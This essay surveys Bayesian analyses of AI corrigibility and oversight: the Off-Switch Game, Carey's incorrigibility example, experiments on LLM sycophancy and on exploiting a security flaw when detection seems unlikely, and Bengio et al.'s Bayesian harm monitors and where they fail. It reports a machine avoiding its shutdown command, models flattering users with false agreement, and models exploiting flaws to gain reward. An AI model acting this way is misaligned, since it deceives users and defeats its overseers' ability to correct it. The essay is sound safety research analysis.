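Doubt about what a person wants can give a machine a reason to let her stop it. Suppose a plan will be either 10 units good or 10 units bad for her, and the machine thinks it is good with probability 60%. Going ahead is worth 2 units on average. If the machine first gives her a chance to stop it, and she always judges correctly, the average rises to 6, because she blocks the plan when it is bad. If she judges wrongly 10% of the time, the average is still 5. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors analysed this kind of choice in 2017 as the Off-Switch Game.

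The advantage of waiting shrinks as the machine becomes more confident in the plan. If it gives the plan a probability *p* of being good, going ahead is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p* − 1. The machine therefore prefers to wait for her judgement only while *p* is below 90%, and above that it acts on its own.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that this loss of deference is justified if the machine's model is correct. In their setting, a person gives an order at each step, and the machine uses the orders to learn what she wants. A machine that acts on its average estimate of her preferences never does worse in expectation than one that always obeys, and it does better if she sometimes makes mistakes. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

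If the model is wrong, the machine may stop deferring when it shouldn't. The driver's machine puts the odds at 400 to 1 that she prefers the old road. If she asks for the motorway, and the machine treats the request as one more noisy choice, the odds only fall to about 150 to 1. She would have to ask six times in a row to bring the odds back to even.

Milli and colleagues simulated a machine that was wrong about which features of an outcome people care about. When its model left out some of those features, it obeyed less often than it should have and could do worse than a machine that always obeyed. When its model included irrelevant features, it obeyed more often than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. They conclude that it is safer to give a machine too many features than too few.

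For example, suppose three options score −1, 0 and 1 on each of two features. Whatever weights the machine gives the features, the middle option is never the single best. A person who asks for it may care about something else, but a machine that considers only those two features has to treat the request as a mistake.

They also suggest that the machine check its model by obeying the first ten orders and testing whether it would have followed each one if that order had been the only evidence about the person's wishes. A machine that uses maximum-likelihood estimates should find that it nearly always would have. If it often wouldn't have, its model probably lacks some features, and it should keep obeying. In simulations this check helped when features were missing and did little harm when they weren't. A wrong assumption about how often people make mistakes doesn't change the maximum-likelihood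 machine's actions, but it can change the Bayesian machine's, because it affects how much weight the evidence gets against the prior.

### An error that no instruction can correct

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine that remains uncertain about a person's wishes but has no reason to listen to her. It can take a safe option worth 1 or start a risky plan, which the person can then order it to abandon for a payoff of 0. The plan is worth 2 − 52*θ*, where *θ* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it is worth either 2 or −50. Only the person knows which.

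In 10% of cases, a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus. The faulty machine calculates that the plan is worth 2 or 54, depending on *θ*. It is uncertain about *θ*, but it would choose the plan over stopping under either value, so nothing the person says about *θ* can change its decision. There is a 5% chance that the machine is faulty and *θ* = 1, which gives the person an expected loss of 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, she is better off without the machine, whatever instructions she gives.

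The earlier theorems don't rule this out because they assume that the machine has the correct posterior over the person's preferences. If the shutdown command is instead hard-wired, the person can guarantee an average of 0.9. But a faulty machine will, if it can, avoid the situation in which she can use the command. If the machine is instead rewarded for shutting down, a machine that works correctly will shut itself down to get the reward. A reward exactly equal to what the machine expected to gain by continuing works if avoiding the command would leave it slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding the command would leave it slightly better off.

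Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small, verified part of the system, not on its whole prior being right. The probabilities and payoffs are invented, so the example can't show how common such failures would be. But it shows that uncertainty about a parameter protects the person only if some value the machine considers would make it stop. Checking for missing features may not help, since Carey points out that a system designed to handle some kinds of misspecification can still resist correction because of others.

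### Approval mistaken for accuracy

Many language models learn partly from people's ratings, and people may approve of an answer because it agrees with them. *Epistemic Traps*, by Xingcheng Xu and co-authors, models a system that can agree with a user's false statement or correct it, after which the user either approves or doesn't. The system assumes that users approve of agreement with probability *θ* and of correction with probability 1 − *θ*, so it can't represent users who usually approve of both answers, or of neither.

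Let *s* be the share of the time that the system agrees, and let $p_A$ and $p_C$ be the true approval rates for agreeing and correcting. The best-fit parameter is

$$\theta^*=s\,p_A+(1-s)(1-p_C)$$

and the system prefers to agree when this is above one half. The table gives the long-run behaviour for some possible approval rates.

| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | System with one parameter | System that knows both rates |
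|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | Corrects | Corrects |
| 70% | 30% | Agrees | Agrees |
| 60% | 70% | Settles on either | Corrects |
| 30% | 40% | Keeps switching, and agrees a third of the time | Corrects |

In the third row, a system that always agrees wins approval 60% of the time and concludes that corrections would win it only 40% of the time. In the last row, a system that always agrees concludes that corrections would win approval 70% of the time. After it switches to correcting, it wins approval only 40% of the time and concludes that agreeing would win it 60% of the time. The paper uses Berk–Nash rationalizability to show that correcting is the only possible long-run behaviour if and only if correcting wins approval more than half the time and agreeing wins it less than half the time. The same equations apply to made-up facts if the system confuses fluency with accuracy.

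The researchers tested these predictions on Qwen2.5, Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In each of 50 rounds, a user made a false claim, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose to agree with it or correct it. The model then received a random score of 1 or 0, and its chance of getting a 1 depended on its choice. The prompt included an instruction to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and the model's last ten results. The researchers ran the experiment ten times for each of 100 combinations of these approval rates, arranged in a grid, and measured how often the model agreed in the last ten rounds and how often it switched.

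The results broadly matched the theory. The models almost never agreed with the false claim when only corrections usually won approval, and they nearly always agreed with it when only agreement did. When both usually won approval, the runs varied widely. When neither did, the models switched most often.

A second experiment was about deception. The model could report a security flaw for 10 points or exploit it, which earned 100 points if nobody caught it and lost 100 otherwise. Exploiting the flaw therefore has the higher expected score if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. One prompt told the model that this chance was under 10% and that the model rarely changes its mind, and a second told it that the chance was over 90%. A third told it to use the observed frequency but keep its estimate between 10% and 60%. Models with the first prompt almost always exploited the flaw, even when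 they were nearly certain to get caught, while models with the second almost never did, even when there was no risk. Models with the third exploited it less as the risk rose, but often still did so when the risk was above 45%.

### Do language models learn as misspecified Bayesians?

The second experiment is weak evidence that the models learn like Bayesians, because the prompts specified their beliefs. A model that only follows instructions would behave the same way.

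The first experiment didn't dictate any beliefs, but a learner with a correctly specified model could produce the same pattern. Suppose it estimates the two approval rates separately, starts both estimates at 50%, remembers only the last ten results and always picks the answer with the higher estimate. If both answers usually win approval, it will tend to stay with the first one that does and never learn about the other. If neither usually wins approval, its estimate for the answer it is using falls below 50%, while its estimate for the other drifts back towards 50% as old results drop out of memory, so it keeps switching. This learner behaves this way because it has a short memory and doesn't explore, not because it confuses approval with accuracy.

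A sharper test would give a model twenty invented results in which 12 of 15 agreements and all 5 corrections won approval. A learner with the single parameter would estimate *θ* at 0.6 and agree. A learner that estimates the two rates separately would correct, since corrections succeeded every time and agreements only 80% of the time. Researchers could also ask the model to predict the approval rate for an answer it hasn't tried. The experiments measured only choices, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

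The experiments also didn't train the models. Based on earlier theoretical work, *Epistemic Traps* treats learning from examples in a prompt as Bayesian updating, and uses it as a proxy for learning from human feedback. But training changes a model's weights by a different process. The results show that the theory can describe some choices models make within a prompt, but they don't show that flattery first arises during training because of a misspecified belief.

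The paper proposes making systems unable to hold the beliefs that would justify unsafe actions, for example by preventing them from ever estimating a low risk of getting caught. Whether this works depends on the stakes. If success is worth 100 points, exploiting the flaw is worthwhile only when the estimated risk is below 45%, so a system that always estimates at least 60% won't do it. If success were worth 1,000 points, that threshold would rise to 90%, and the same system could exploit the flaw.

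### Guarantees from a Bayesian world-model

Another group of proposals uses a Bayesian system to judge whether another system's actions are safe. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the system's theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If the committee approves an action only when its most worried member thinks the risk is acceptable, then the member who is right must think so too. To keep far-fetched theories from blocking everything, the system consults only plausible ones:

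1. It ranks its theories by posterior probability.
2. It keeps each theory that has at least a share *α* of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it.
3. It rejects an action if any theory it has kept puts the chance of harm above a set limit.

If *α* is less than *δ* times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the true theory is always among those kept. The real chance of harm then never exceeds the highest estimate from the kept theories. For a true theory with a prior of 1% and a *δ* of 5%, *α* has to be below 0.0005, and if the prior is zero, no positive *α* meets the condition.

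Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds need this grain of truth. They note that without it the system would converge on the best-fitting theories, as in Berk's theorem, but this convergence doesn't preserve the guarantee. Suppose an action causes harm 10% of the time, and the system has two equally probable theories, which put the risk at 1% and 50%. The 1% theory has the smaller KL divergence. With *α* at 0.0005, there is about a 99% chance that after 300 observations the system no longer uses the 50% theory. If its risk limit is 5%, it then approves the action, even though the true risk is twice the limit.

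Their experiment didn't test this case, because the system's 1,024 hypotheses about the rewards always included the true one. An agent chose among ten options, and the episode ended in an "explosion" if the reward was too high. The system rejected almost every action when *α* was small, but when *α* was near 1 it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent.

The method offers some protection when two theories fit equally well. One theory might predict when harm happens and another when a sensor records it. As long as the sensor works, no data can distinguish them, but with a small enough *α* the system will probably keep consulting both. It can then reject a first attempt to tamper with the sensor, if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

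Bengio and colleagues suggest, as an open problem, finding bounds based on partial explanations, so that no single theory would have to be right about everything. Infra-Bayesianism has a similar aim. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using a system called Scientist AI to check other systems' actions. The paper recognises a related difficulty, that the system's estimates of what would happen in a scenario are undefined if it gives that scenario a probability of effectively zero. The paper recommends caution in such cases, but the system can only be cautious about scenarios it can describe.

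Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the Scientist AI idea further. Their system learns from records that separate established facts from people's claims, and estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. They require that at least one of its causal models be correct and that every causal model have a positive prior. They defend this by pointing out that the models can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which should be enough to express every known scientific theory.

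This makes it more plausible that the set contains a correct model. A real system might still fail to find that model or to work out what it implies, and Bengio and colleagues accept that their system can only approximate the posterior.

Bengio and colleagues' main safety theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, without assuming a grain of truth. The chance is at most the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error before training, and the factor by which training can increase that share. If the first were one in a million and the second a thousand, the chance would be at most 0.1%. They argue that the product should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in training rewards them, but they haven't measured either number.

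The theorem avoids the grain-of-truth assumption by defining danger according to the ideal posterior instead of the real world. If an action's risk is 1% under that posterior but 10% in reality, a predictor that gives 1% is honest and counts as safe. Bengio and colleagues say that whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards is a separate question, which their theorems don't settle.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) instead gives the agent a universal prior, like Solomonoff's, and a set of trusted mentors. When the agent's uncertainty suggests that pursuing its goal is risky, it hands control to a mentor. The paper proves that the agent's average performance eventually comes close to or exceeds the best mentor's. It also proves that the agent, while pursuing its goal, won't cause any given event with a short enough description before a mentor has. The prior can't be computed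 exactly, and the paper leaves computable approximations to future work.
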